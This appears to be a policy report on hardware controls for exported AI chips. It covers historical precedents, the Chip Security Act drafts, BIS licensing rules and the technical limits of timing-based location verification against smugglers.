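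### Copy controls and the authority to require them

In the late 1980s, record companies feared that digital tape recorders would let people make endless perfect copies of music. In response, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made it illegal to import, make or distribute a consumer digital audio recorder without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. A recorder with this system could copy an original disc, but it added a marker to the copy's digital signal, and other recorders with the system would not copy a marked recording.

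Congress presented the Audio Home Recording Act as a bargain. Manufacturers paid a royalty on recorders and blank media, and in return the Act protected them, and consumers who copied music for private use, from certain copyright lawsuits. The recorders did what the Act required. But it covered only devices made mainly to record music, and people were soon copying and sharing music files on general-purpose computers, which it left out. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* that the Rio, an early portable music player, also fell outside the Act because it took its files from a computer's hard drive. The requirement is still law, but few people now use the recorders it covers.

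Television companies later wanted something similar for digital broadcasts. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, required digital television receivers made from July 1, 2005 to recognise a "broadcast flag". The flag was a code in the broadcast that would prevent receivers from redistributing the programme, according to FindLaw's text of *American Library Association v. FCC*. Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the requirement in court.

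The challengers to the FCC's broadcast flag rule won in May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline. Nobody disputed that the FCC could regulate broadcasting, but the court held that its general powers did not cover what a receiver does after a transmission is complete. The flag took effect only then, when the receiver stored or copied the programme. Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Television "Broadcast Flag" Regulations* (2005) notes that the challengers contrasted the flag with the FCC's earlier requirement that every television receive UHF channels, which Congress had specifically authorised.

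The case matters for any agency that wants to dictate how a product works, because power over a transaction, such as a broadcast or an export, does not automatically include power over what the product does afterwards. Clipper had raised the same issue. In a 1994 opinion cited by the National Research Council, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said the government would need new legislation to require the chip beyond federal computer systems. The navigation limit avoids this difficulty because it applies at export and leaves the design to the manufacturer.

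### Restrictions that no law required

In early 2021, people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, earning coins by running calculations, were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Nvidia gave its new RTX 3060 card a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved the mining speed. The limiter depended on a check between the chip, the card's built-in software and the driver, the program a computer uses to operate the card.

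The RTX 3060's mining limiter failed within about a month because Nvidia itself released a test driver containing internal code without the full limiter, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported. Nvidia withdrew the file, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* noted that miners could keep sharing copies indefinitely.

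Nvidia then put a revised limiter on most cards in the series. NiceHash, which makes mining software, had recovered 70% of full speed by August 2021. In May 2022 it reached 100% on all but two of the limited models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Those two had a third version of the limiter, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported soon afterwards that NiceHash had restored 90% of their speed. Miners had good reason to use the software, because full speed earned them more money every day and nobody would fine them for removing the limiter. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, after which the limiter no longer had a purpose.

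In 2013, DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, introduced no-fly zones around places such as airports. It used geofencing, a feature that limits what a device can do based on its location. After drones came close to aircraft at New York's Kennedy Airport in 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed a law requiring geofencing in every drone sold in the United States. Leswing (2015) reported that the bill had stalled but that the industry seemed willing to deal with the problem itself.

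For most of the next decade DJI did so. Then, on January 13, 2025, it replaced its own maps in the United States with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that pilots who fly towards one now see an alert they can bypass. DJI (2025) said the change followed a similar one in Europe and fitted the aims of the FAA's Remote ID rule, under which drones broadcast their identity and position. These broadcasts help the authorities find an offender, but the drone no longer prevents the offence. DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) said the change placed full responsibility on the operator.

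The Droning Company cited a collision between an unauthorised DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles on January 9 as a reason to doubt that all pilots would follow the rules. The collision happened four days before the change, so the old system had not prevented it.

### Why some controls lasted

A built-in control seems more likely to survive if the device can measure what the rule is about, few companies make the product or a substitute for it, few users want to evade the rule, and there is no shared secret that would defeat the control everywhere if it leaked. The table compares the cases on these four conditions. It omits the broadcast flag, which never came into use.

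| Control | Can the device measure the rule? | Makers, including of substitutes | Demand for evasion | Shared secret | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Only in part | Many | High | Yes | Abandoned by about 2000 |
| Export-grade encryption | Yes | Many | High | No, but servers shared primes | Rule relaxed around 2000; flaws found in 2015 |
| Navigation limits | Yes | Few for most buyers | Low | No | Still in force |
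| Serial Copy Management System | Yes | Few for recorders, many for computers | High | No | Still law, but computers bypassed it |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Indirectly | One | High | In effect, one driver | Mostly defeated within about 15 months |
| DJI's geofencing | Yes | One dominant maker | Moderate | No | DJI ended it in the US in 2025 |

Being able to measure what a rule restricts helps a device enforce it, but does not guarantee success. Navigation receivers calculate their speed, and drones their position, as part of their normal operation. A Clipper chip could check that an access field was well formed but not that it could be used to decrypt the call, a gap that Blaze found. Nvidia's limiter had to infer mining from the pattern of a card's calculations. Music recorders could easily read a copy marker, and software can easily count the bits in its own key, but those controls failed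 for other reasons.

Counting a product's manufacturers can be misleading unless the count includes makers of substitutes. A single company, Mykotronx, programmed every Clipper chip, but that made no difference to customers who could encrypt their calls with something else. Recorder makers obeyed the 1992 Act, but people made copies on computers instead. Miners didn't even need a substitute for Nvidia's restricted card, because they could keep it and change its software. Having few manufacturers makes a control easier to introduce, but does much less to keep it working once customers own the product.

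Differences in demand for evasion fit the outcomes best. Hardly anyone needs a civilian receiver that works at twice the speed of an airliner. Miners, music fans and companies with secrets to protect had strong reasons to get around their restrictions, and they either succeeded or bought something else. Demand can also grow after a rule is written. When the export rules for encryption took shape, governments and banks were the main users, but by the late 1990s anyone who shopped online needed encryption.

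The evidence on shared secrets is more mixed. All Clipper chips held the same family key, and the agencies would have stored the unit keys together in large databases. No one is known to have stolen either, but the risk of theft gave customers a reason to avoid Clipper. The driver Nvidia released by mistake is a closer example of the danger, because that one file removed the limiter for anyone who could get a copy. Logjam shows that shared values can be a weakness even when they are public, since one calculation on the common primes was enough to threaten most of the servers that still used the export method.

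None of the four conditions explains why DJI's geofencing ended. The system could measure what the rule restricted, it came from a dominant manufacturer, and it had run for more than eleven years. DJI stopped because it was free to, whereas a maker of navigation receivers that removed its speed limit would need licences for sales that are now routine. The incentive to avoid licensing may be a fifth condition, but only one of the cases clearly lasted, so nobody can say how much each condition contributes.

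Controls on AI chips would have two advantages. A location check measures a physical quantity, and very few companies design the most advanced chips. But the smuggling trade shows that demand for evasion is strong, and in that respect the closest precedent is the mining limiter, which Nvidia also designed. Engineers can choose whether a chip control depends on a shared secret. Lawmakers could also make export licences easier to get for chips that carry the control, using the same incentive that has kept the navigation limit in place.

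## What would US law require of exported AI chips?

As of December 7, 2026, no US statute requires an exported AI chip to show where it is. The main proposal for such a requirement is the Chip Security Act (S. 1705 in the Senate and H.R. 3447 in the House). Its supporters have rewritten it since 2025, and the later text would let the Commerce Department meet its obligations without requiring any new chip feature. In November 2026 BIS extended its licence rules, and Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to run location software.

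### From a location check to a choice of methods

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before its export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The technique had to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so the requirement depended on a workable check already existing.

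In a second stage, the Commerce and Defense Departments would study stronger mechanisms within a year, including ways to prevent tampering, verify what work a chip was doing and change how an illegally acquired chip functioned. They would assess what each method cost, whether it slowed the chip or opened new security holes, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. If the Secretary judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, the bill obliged him to require them within two more years. A law that began with location could therefore have led to controls on use, and perhaps to a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely.

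In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a much longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require Commerce to study possible mechanisms before writing rules. Commerce would start the study on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the law on December 31, 2026, those deadlines would fall on July 29, September 27 and December 31, 2027. If the 2025 bill were signed on the same day, it would require location checks by June 29, 2027.

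The test that a chip must pass also changed. Under the June text, a mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds. Suppose a licensed buyer in Malaysia quietly resells its chips to an unknown company in Thailand. Under the 2025 bill, an exporter with a licence for those chips would have had to report the resale once it had credible information about it. Verification under the 2026 test would not show a violation until the chips went on to China.

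Commerce also gained more say over how strict the requirement would be. The version that a House committee approved in March applied the requirement "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June text applies it only as far as is consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
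|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A way to verify illegal diversion within one year |
| Accepted methods | Any that verify location | Audits, company statements, timing checks or others that Commerce approves |
| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Study within two years, then yearly for three years; Commerce may require those it finds appropriate |
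| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Record of chips and users | Commerce may keep one, with information from licence holders | Commerce may keep one, with information from the whole supply chain |
| Waiver | None | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

### What counts as a chip security mechanism

The 2025 bill's one-line definition of a "chip security mechanism" covered software, firmware (the low-level software inside a device), hardware and physical security. The June text keeps that definition and adds examples, two of which involve no technology in the chip.

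The first example is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company warned of an inspection can hide the evidence. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support the objection.

Commerce could also accept periodic statements from a company headquartered in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation it considers reliable. The statement must confirm that all the chips are accounted for. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips and of their operation, repair and disposal. This option would suit a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. The text calls such a statement an "attestation", which can confuse engineers, who use the word for a message signed by the hardware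 itself. Here the company signs, so the statement's reliability depends on the company's honesty and its fear of prosecution.

The third example is a timing check against a trusted landmark server. Commerce may also accept any other method or combination of methods that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

Only the timing check is clearly a built-in control. Audits and company statements are ways to check that companies follow legal terms. The Act lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the department could demand timing checks from a new cloud provider in Thailand and accept a signed statement from an American one in Ireland. That would concentrate enforcement where smuggling is most likely. But a Commerce Secretary who disliked tracking chips could accept audits from everyone and still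 comply with the law. The final rule would therefore determine whether the Act mandated built-in controls.

### What the bill does not direct

A list near the end of the June text rules out reading it as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that meaningfully weakens the chip's cybersecurity. The list also rules out reading the text as directing him to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States.

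Not directing Commerce to require a kill switch is weaker than forbidding it to do so. The same list preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers, and a future Secretary could try to use those to require one. The Secretary would have to show that the powers cover such a requirement. The broadcast-flag case, in which a court struck down a design rule for televisions because Congress had not authorised it, suggests that a manufacturer would have a good argument that they do not. The June text also drops two subjects from the later studies, verifying a chip's work and changing how a stolen chip functions, but Commerce could still study both because the text keeps a general category for any other method of preventing unauthorised use.

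The text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors, chips that mainly route network traffic, and anything sold for use outside a data centre. The duty falls on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, not on factories that only manufacture them to someone else's design.

The exemption for chips inside the United States could matter more than it seems to, because smugglers may buy from American sellers. In the alleged Thailand scheme, for example, the buyers approached a seller in California. If Nvidia put the same location software in every chip, the exemption would make little difference to such buyers. But if it sold a domestic version without the software, as some makers of satellite-navigation receivers once sold faster models at home, smugglers would look for that version.

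### Reports, records and the waiver

The 2025 bill required anyone with an export licence or other authorization to tell BIS promptly about "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering, including attempts to disable or fool the location check. Under the June text, Commerce's final rule "may include" this duty but doesn't have to.

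If Commerce did include the duty, it would be broader in one respect than the duty in the 2025 bill. The exporter would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. A chip that stopped responding would therefore lead to a report, whereas under the 2025 bill an exporter could have argued that a lack of response was not credible information. This would also produce more false alarms from broken equipment, and BIS has few investigators to sort through them.

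Both versions allow Commerce to verify who owns an exported chip and where it is. They also allow, but don't require, Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip with its location and current user. The record would let BIS follow chips through distributors and resellers. The 2025 bill let Commerce demand information for the record only from holders of licences or other authorizations. The June text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips, which could include a freight company or a data centre's security contractor.

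The waiver in the June text responds to a fear that tracking would drive customers to foreign chips. Commerce would compare foreign chips with American ones every year. After consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments, the Commerce Secretary could waive any of the requirements if he found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt adequately with foreign chips outside the rules. He would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. These conditions look demanding, but the text gives Congress no power to block the waiver.

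### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its revised version on March 26, 2026, by a reported 42 votes to 0. Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The bill therefore often carries measures that might not get a vote of their own. By mid-July there was a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China, and Chow (2026) reported the Chinese government's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

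The House passed its defence bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill also contains the SAVE America Act, a disputed measure on voter eligibility that could delay the whole package. The Senate Armed Services Committee has a different bill, which Cooper and Burke compared with the House's in October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Negotiators from the two chambers have to agree on a single version, and they can change Huizenga's proposed wording.

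Senator Tim Scott's vote was important in those negotiations because he chairs the Banking Committee, which has had Cotton's bill since May 2025. On December 3, the day Huang testified to his committee, Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. The best-known of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

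Despite approval from negotiators, no version of the Chip Security Act had become law by December 7. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, was still urging the Senate to pass the legislation in remarks his office released on December 6, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He listed Cotton among the senators with export-control measures "baked into" the defence bill. The next day, Scott told an interviewer only that three major bills could accompany the next legislation to become law, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

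### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has objected to requirements that it calls "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Opponents also argue that tracking features could make chips easier to hack.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who backs the Act and also plans a bill on operating licences for chips, describes the industry's views differently. According to Newsroom America's November 2026 summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia privately told Foster that the Act's tracking requirements were technically doable. This is one side's account of a private conversation, which is weak evidence on its own. Nvidia's public conduct is stronger evidence. By the end of that month, the company had location software running on more than 100,000 chips and had decided to make some customers use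 it.

That largely answers the objection that a check is infeasible, at least if it runs in software. The June text further weakens that objection because it requires only techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, accepts audits as an alternative and does not direct Commerce to demand new hardware. A better objection is that the software is untested against smugglers. So far it has mostly run for customers who chose to install it, who probably have the least to hide. Those results reveal little about how well it would work against a smuggler who controls the data centre and has millions of dollars at stake.

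The reference to the day of enactment could also delay the use of better checks. If engineers invented a much better check six months after the law passed, Commerce might have to wait for the first study of enhancements, due within two years, before requiring it. It would then have up to two more years to impose the requirement.

### The licence rule already in force

While Congress negotiated, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted under its existing powers. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency collects comments. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), Commerce relied on the 2018 export-control law to skip the usual advance notice. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS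 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. "Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, adopted under an executive order.

The rule's best-known part, the licence requirement for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve local customers and later starts renting capacity above the rule's threshold to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use, even if it was not involved in the original export. Data centres that were already doing such business have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about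 the legality of those earlier arrangements are open to challenge.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt. The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, since the same chips can train a recommender one week and a general-purpose model the next. BIS will have to rely on what operators tell it or what investigators find to determine that use.

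A second part of the rule, which bears more directly on smuggling, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Many smuggling schemes begin with a lawful sale, and in these countries that sale will now usually need the government's permission. BIS can then examine the buyer before the chips leave, but much of its information will still come from the buyer and the seller, and a company able to forge documents for Super Micro's auditors could also forge them for a licence application.

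BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower standing in the export-control system on countries that tolerate evasion. Such penalties give those governments a reason to help American investigators.

The rule's summary lists licences, checks on who owns the customers, and reports to the government, but no location check or other feature in the chip. The rule also addresses tenants, which the Chip Security Act largely does not.

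### What Nvidia requires of its customers

On November 30, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool, which Nvidia introduced in 2025 and offers for free, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that Nvidia has also marketed it as a way for customers to see all their chips on one screen, monitor their health and check cryptographically that nobody has altered them.

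The 100,000 chips now using the tool are fewer than Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported by November 2025. The new requirement should raise that number, and it targets neoclouds, which are the right customers to target for catching smugglers who run working cloud companies. As announced, it would miss shell companies that buy from resellers, because they are not neoclouds.

The requirement to run Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's policy, not law. A neocloud in Malaysia, for example, is legally required to follow the licence rules, and BIS can penalise it if it doesn't. If it switched off Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia can refuse to sell it more chips, but BIS could not fine it for that alone. Lying to BIS about where the chips were would be an offence. Nvidia could also relax the policy on its own, as DJI did with its no-fly zones. The announcement set no start date for the requirement and no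 penalty for refusing.

Licensing could still give the tool some legal weight before Congress acts. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped them get approved. BIS already attaches detailed technical conditions to some licences for China. If BIS began to favour applicants who ran the tool, or made using it a licence condition, removing the tool could breach export law.

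## How can a chip prove where it is, and how reliable is the proof?

Nvidia's location software and the timing check in the Chip Security Act both measure how quickly a chip responds to a landmark server. A quick response shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little because many things besides distance can delay a message.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued for using this timing method on AI chips in its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS compared the method with satellite positioning and with tracking by internet address or mobile-phone mast, and judged timing the most promising of the three. It also warned that a capable opponent could still manipulate the result.

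### The exchange step by step

The check has to establish which chip answered as well as how quickly. Advanced AI chips can already identify themselves through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key for signing and keeps a matching public key, which can verify the chip's signatures but not produce them.

The landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. When the signature arrives, the server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key. The number has to be new each time, because otherwise the owner could record one answer, leave an ordinary computer behind to replay it, and ship the chip abroad.

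Most AI chips cannot run the exchange by themselves, so the server's ordinary processor passes the messages back and forth, according to an unsigned technical memo with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. This is safe as long as the processor can relay signatures but not create them. The memo suggests that each landmark repeat the exchange about 20 times and keep the fastest result, because congestion can only slow a message down.

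The server then converts the time into a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, t is the time for the round trip, and v is the speed of the signal. The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance at fibre speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed, the strictest assumption. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign the number, which makes the chip seem slightly farther away than it is.

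Suppose an owner has declared that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server about 300 km away in Singapore sends it a query and receives the answer 6 milliseconds later. The chip is at most 600 km from Singapore if the signals travelled at fibre speed, and at most 900 km if they travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not have sent that answer, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds in a vacuum and 26 through fibre.

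A chip in Singapore or on Sumatra could have replied just as quickly, so the answer does not prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, or even in Malaysia. This level of precision would be enough for the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, which deals with chips that reach China or another destination of concern. If a licence named a particular data centre, checking the chip's location would require a landmark server much closer to that data centre.

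IAPS worked through a similar case with measured internet delays. A signal from Tokyo reached Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds one way, which put a chip in Tokyo within 933 km of Osaka and therefore outside China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allowed a distance of up to 4,848 km, though the real distance is under 1,400 km. A delay that long would have left China as a possible location and given an investigator reason to ask questions, though it would not have proved that the chip was there.

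### Why satellite positioning is a poor substitute

Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, but its signals are weak and often fail to get through the walls of a data centre. A chip would also need an antenna, which current AI chips do not have.

The more serious problem is that the owner controls everything around the receiver. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200. Another team steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. A smuggler could play a false signal to a chip in Shenzhen, and the chip, working correctly, would report that it was in Malaysia. Internet addresses have the same weakness, since a user can route traffic through another country. In a timing check, the landmark server, which the owner does not control, makes the measurement.

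Some newer satellite services authenticate their signals. The unsigned memo suggests using these services alongside timing at data centres close to a restricted country, where a few kilometres matter. The owner would have to agree to install antennas.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another idea, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. This would expose a smuggler who removed a few servers from a large installation, but not one who moved the whole group at once. It also would not show where any of the systems were.

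### What an owner can do to the delay

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply, for example by sending it on a detour, but cannot make it travel faster than light. A chip can therefore seem farther from a landmark server than it is, but not nearer. If the rule requires a quick reply, adding delay does not help a smuggler, because a chip that answers late remains unverified. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that a heavily delayed chip might appear to be almost anywhere on Earth, which is itself suspicious.

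This protection depends on using the delay only to set a maximum distance. Many systems for locating computers instead estimate the most likely position from typical delays, and an owner can distort those estimates by adding delay. IAPS cites an experiment in which this moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going undetected.

Private fibre lines can make a distant chip appear closer to such systems than it is. They have fewer detours and less congestion than the public internet, so the chip's replies arrive sooner than they normally would from that distance. These replies still cannot travel faster than light does in fibre. A radio or laser link through air or space can exceed that limit, because signals travel faster there than in glass, although switching between fibre and the other link adds delay. The speed of light in a vacuum is the only limit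 that applies to every kind of connection.

But using the vacuum limit would make more honest chips fail. If IAPS had applied it to the chip in Tokyo, the maximum distance from Osaka would have been 1,400 km instead of 933, just enough to include Shanghai. After some trials with real delays, IAPS thought honest chips might fail a vacuum-speed check more than half the time. Stricter limits therefore require more landmark servers. One in Tokyo itself would largely solve the problem, since a nearby chip could answer it in a millisecond or two.

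### Tests so far

Engineers have already demonstrated a basic location check on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer reports that the demonstration used servers rented from Google as landmarks. It showed that an existing chip can identify itself and answer a timed challenge, but it did not test what a hostile owner could do.

Nvidia's own tool works in much the same way. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes optional software that uses the chip's security features and times its communication with Nvidia's servers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is more than enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

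The most detailed public test of accuracy comes from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), which measured chips rented from cloud companies. The paper addresses providers that lie to customers about where a chip is, but the same arithmetic applies to government checks. The first test timed signals between a machine supposedly in Sofia, Bulgaria, and 30 reference points around the world. Each travel time gave a circle around a reference point that had to contain the machine, so a claimed site outside even one circle had to be false.

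Alpay and Alpay report that the Sofia test rejected 9 of 11 false sites, but their detailed results list ten false sites and Sofia itself. The only false site to pass was Reykjavik. The test was coarse. All nine rejected sites were outside Europe, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. A circle of that size around Singapore would include Shenzhen.

Alpay and Alpay ran a second test, on an Nvidia B200, using a public network of measuring devices with known positions. Of the 169 devices that responded, one recorded a reply time too short to be possible from its registered location, so they discarded it. Measurements from the other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false sites. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which set a limit of 79 km on its distance from the chip. For an older V100 chip, the nearest device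 set a limit of 298 km, and the result was accurate only to within 270 km.

These results support the method's geometry more than its security, partly because the cloud providers did not try to cheat. The devices in the B200 test also timed a reply from the server's network connection, not from the chip, and Alpay and Alpay identified the chip through a separate measurement. A smuggler could pass such a check by removing the chip and leaving the server in place. A check for export enforcement would have to time a reply signed by the chip itself.

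### Copied keys and fingerprints

Leaving a relay in Kuala Lumpur doesn't help a smuggler who moves a chip to Shenzhen, because the challenge still has to travel to Shenzhen for the chip to sign it, and the response has to travel back. But if the smuggler can copy the chip's secret key, a decoy in Kuala Lumpur could use it to answer every challenge correctly and on time while the real chip runs in China.

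The key is in a part of the chip that is "very small and difficult to remove", James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers. But Nvidia did not design the chip's security features to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel warn that specialised laboratory equipment could extract the key. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues list protection against well-resourced physical attackers, including states, among the problems that still need research.

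Extracting keys would probably be a slow way to smuggle chips in bulk, because every chip has a different key. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to repeat the laboratory work 10,000 times, at some risk of ruining each chip. A software flaw that exposed keys without laboratory work would be far more damaging, because it could affect every chip of the same model.

Tee and Happel propose to identify chips by the tiny physical variations that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model, instead of by a stored key. Their program makes many parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. That order differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the details of the race, so an owner cannot reuse a saved result. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling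 it, and a landmark server would later request one of them.

They tested the idea on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. From a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they used the better match of two runs, they identified it every time (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

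Twenty-four chips is a small sample, and two chips are more likely to have similar fingerprints in a larger one. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after shipping, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. Alpay and Alpay found that a different kind of fingerprint, based on how quickly parts of a chip can reach its memory, barely changed during six hours of heavy work. This is encouraging, but six hours is a tiny part of a chip's working life.

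The greatest difficulty is that the fingerprint program is slow. Tee and Happel note that an owner who made it run faster could use the time saved to hide a signal's extra travel time to a more distant chip. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% speedup would save 29 milliseconds, more than the 26 milliseconds a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back through fibre. An owner might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to do without it. Until researchers have a much faster fingerprint, or can show that nobody can speed this one up, the fingerprint is better suited to confirming a chip's identity than to replacing the key in a timed reply.

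### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected to a landmark server. A company does not need the internet to train a model once it has the data, so a smuggler could keep the chips in China permanently offline. The only evidence would then be their failure to reply, but a chip may also fail to reply because it is in storage or under repair, or because a firewall is blocking the challenge. The unsigned memo therefore proposes that owners open their networks to the landmark servers and report any chip they sell or scrap.

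Chips also send no replies while in transit. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method offers little visibility between export and installation, when many smugglers act. In the Super Micro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked servers for China after they had reached the buyer's country. If nobody had switched the servers on in that country, a timing check would have shown only that an expected first reply never came. A deadline for that reply would shorten the gap, but it would have to allow for customs delays and data centres that open late.

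An honest owner's chip can look suspicious because internet traffic does not follow the shortest path. IAPS cites a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, though the cities are about 7,500 km apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A chip on a bad route may never answer quickly enough to prove its location, however often the server tries. The memo recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious, which helps with temporary congestion but not with a permanently indirect route.

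The margin is even smaller near borders. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so a landmark server in Gdansk would need a reply in less than 0.7 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad on the strictest bound. To get a reply that quickly, the server would have to be in the same city as the chip and have a very direct connection to it.

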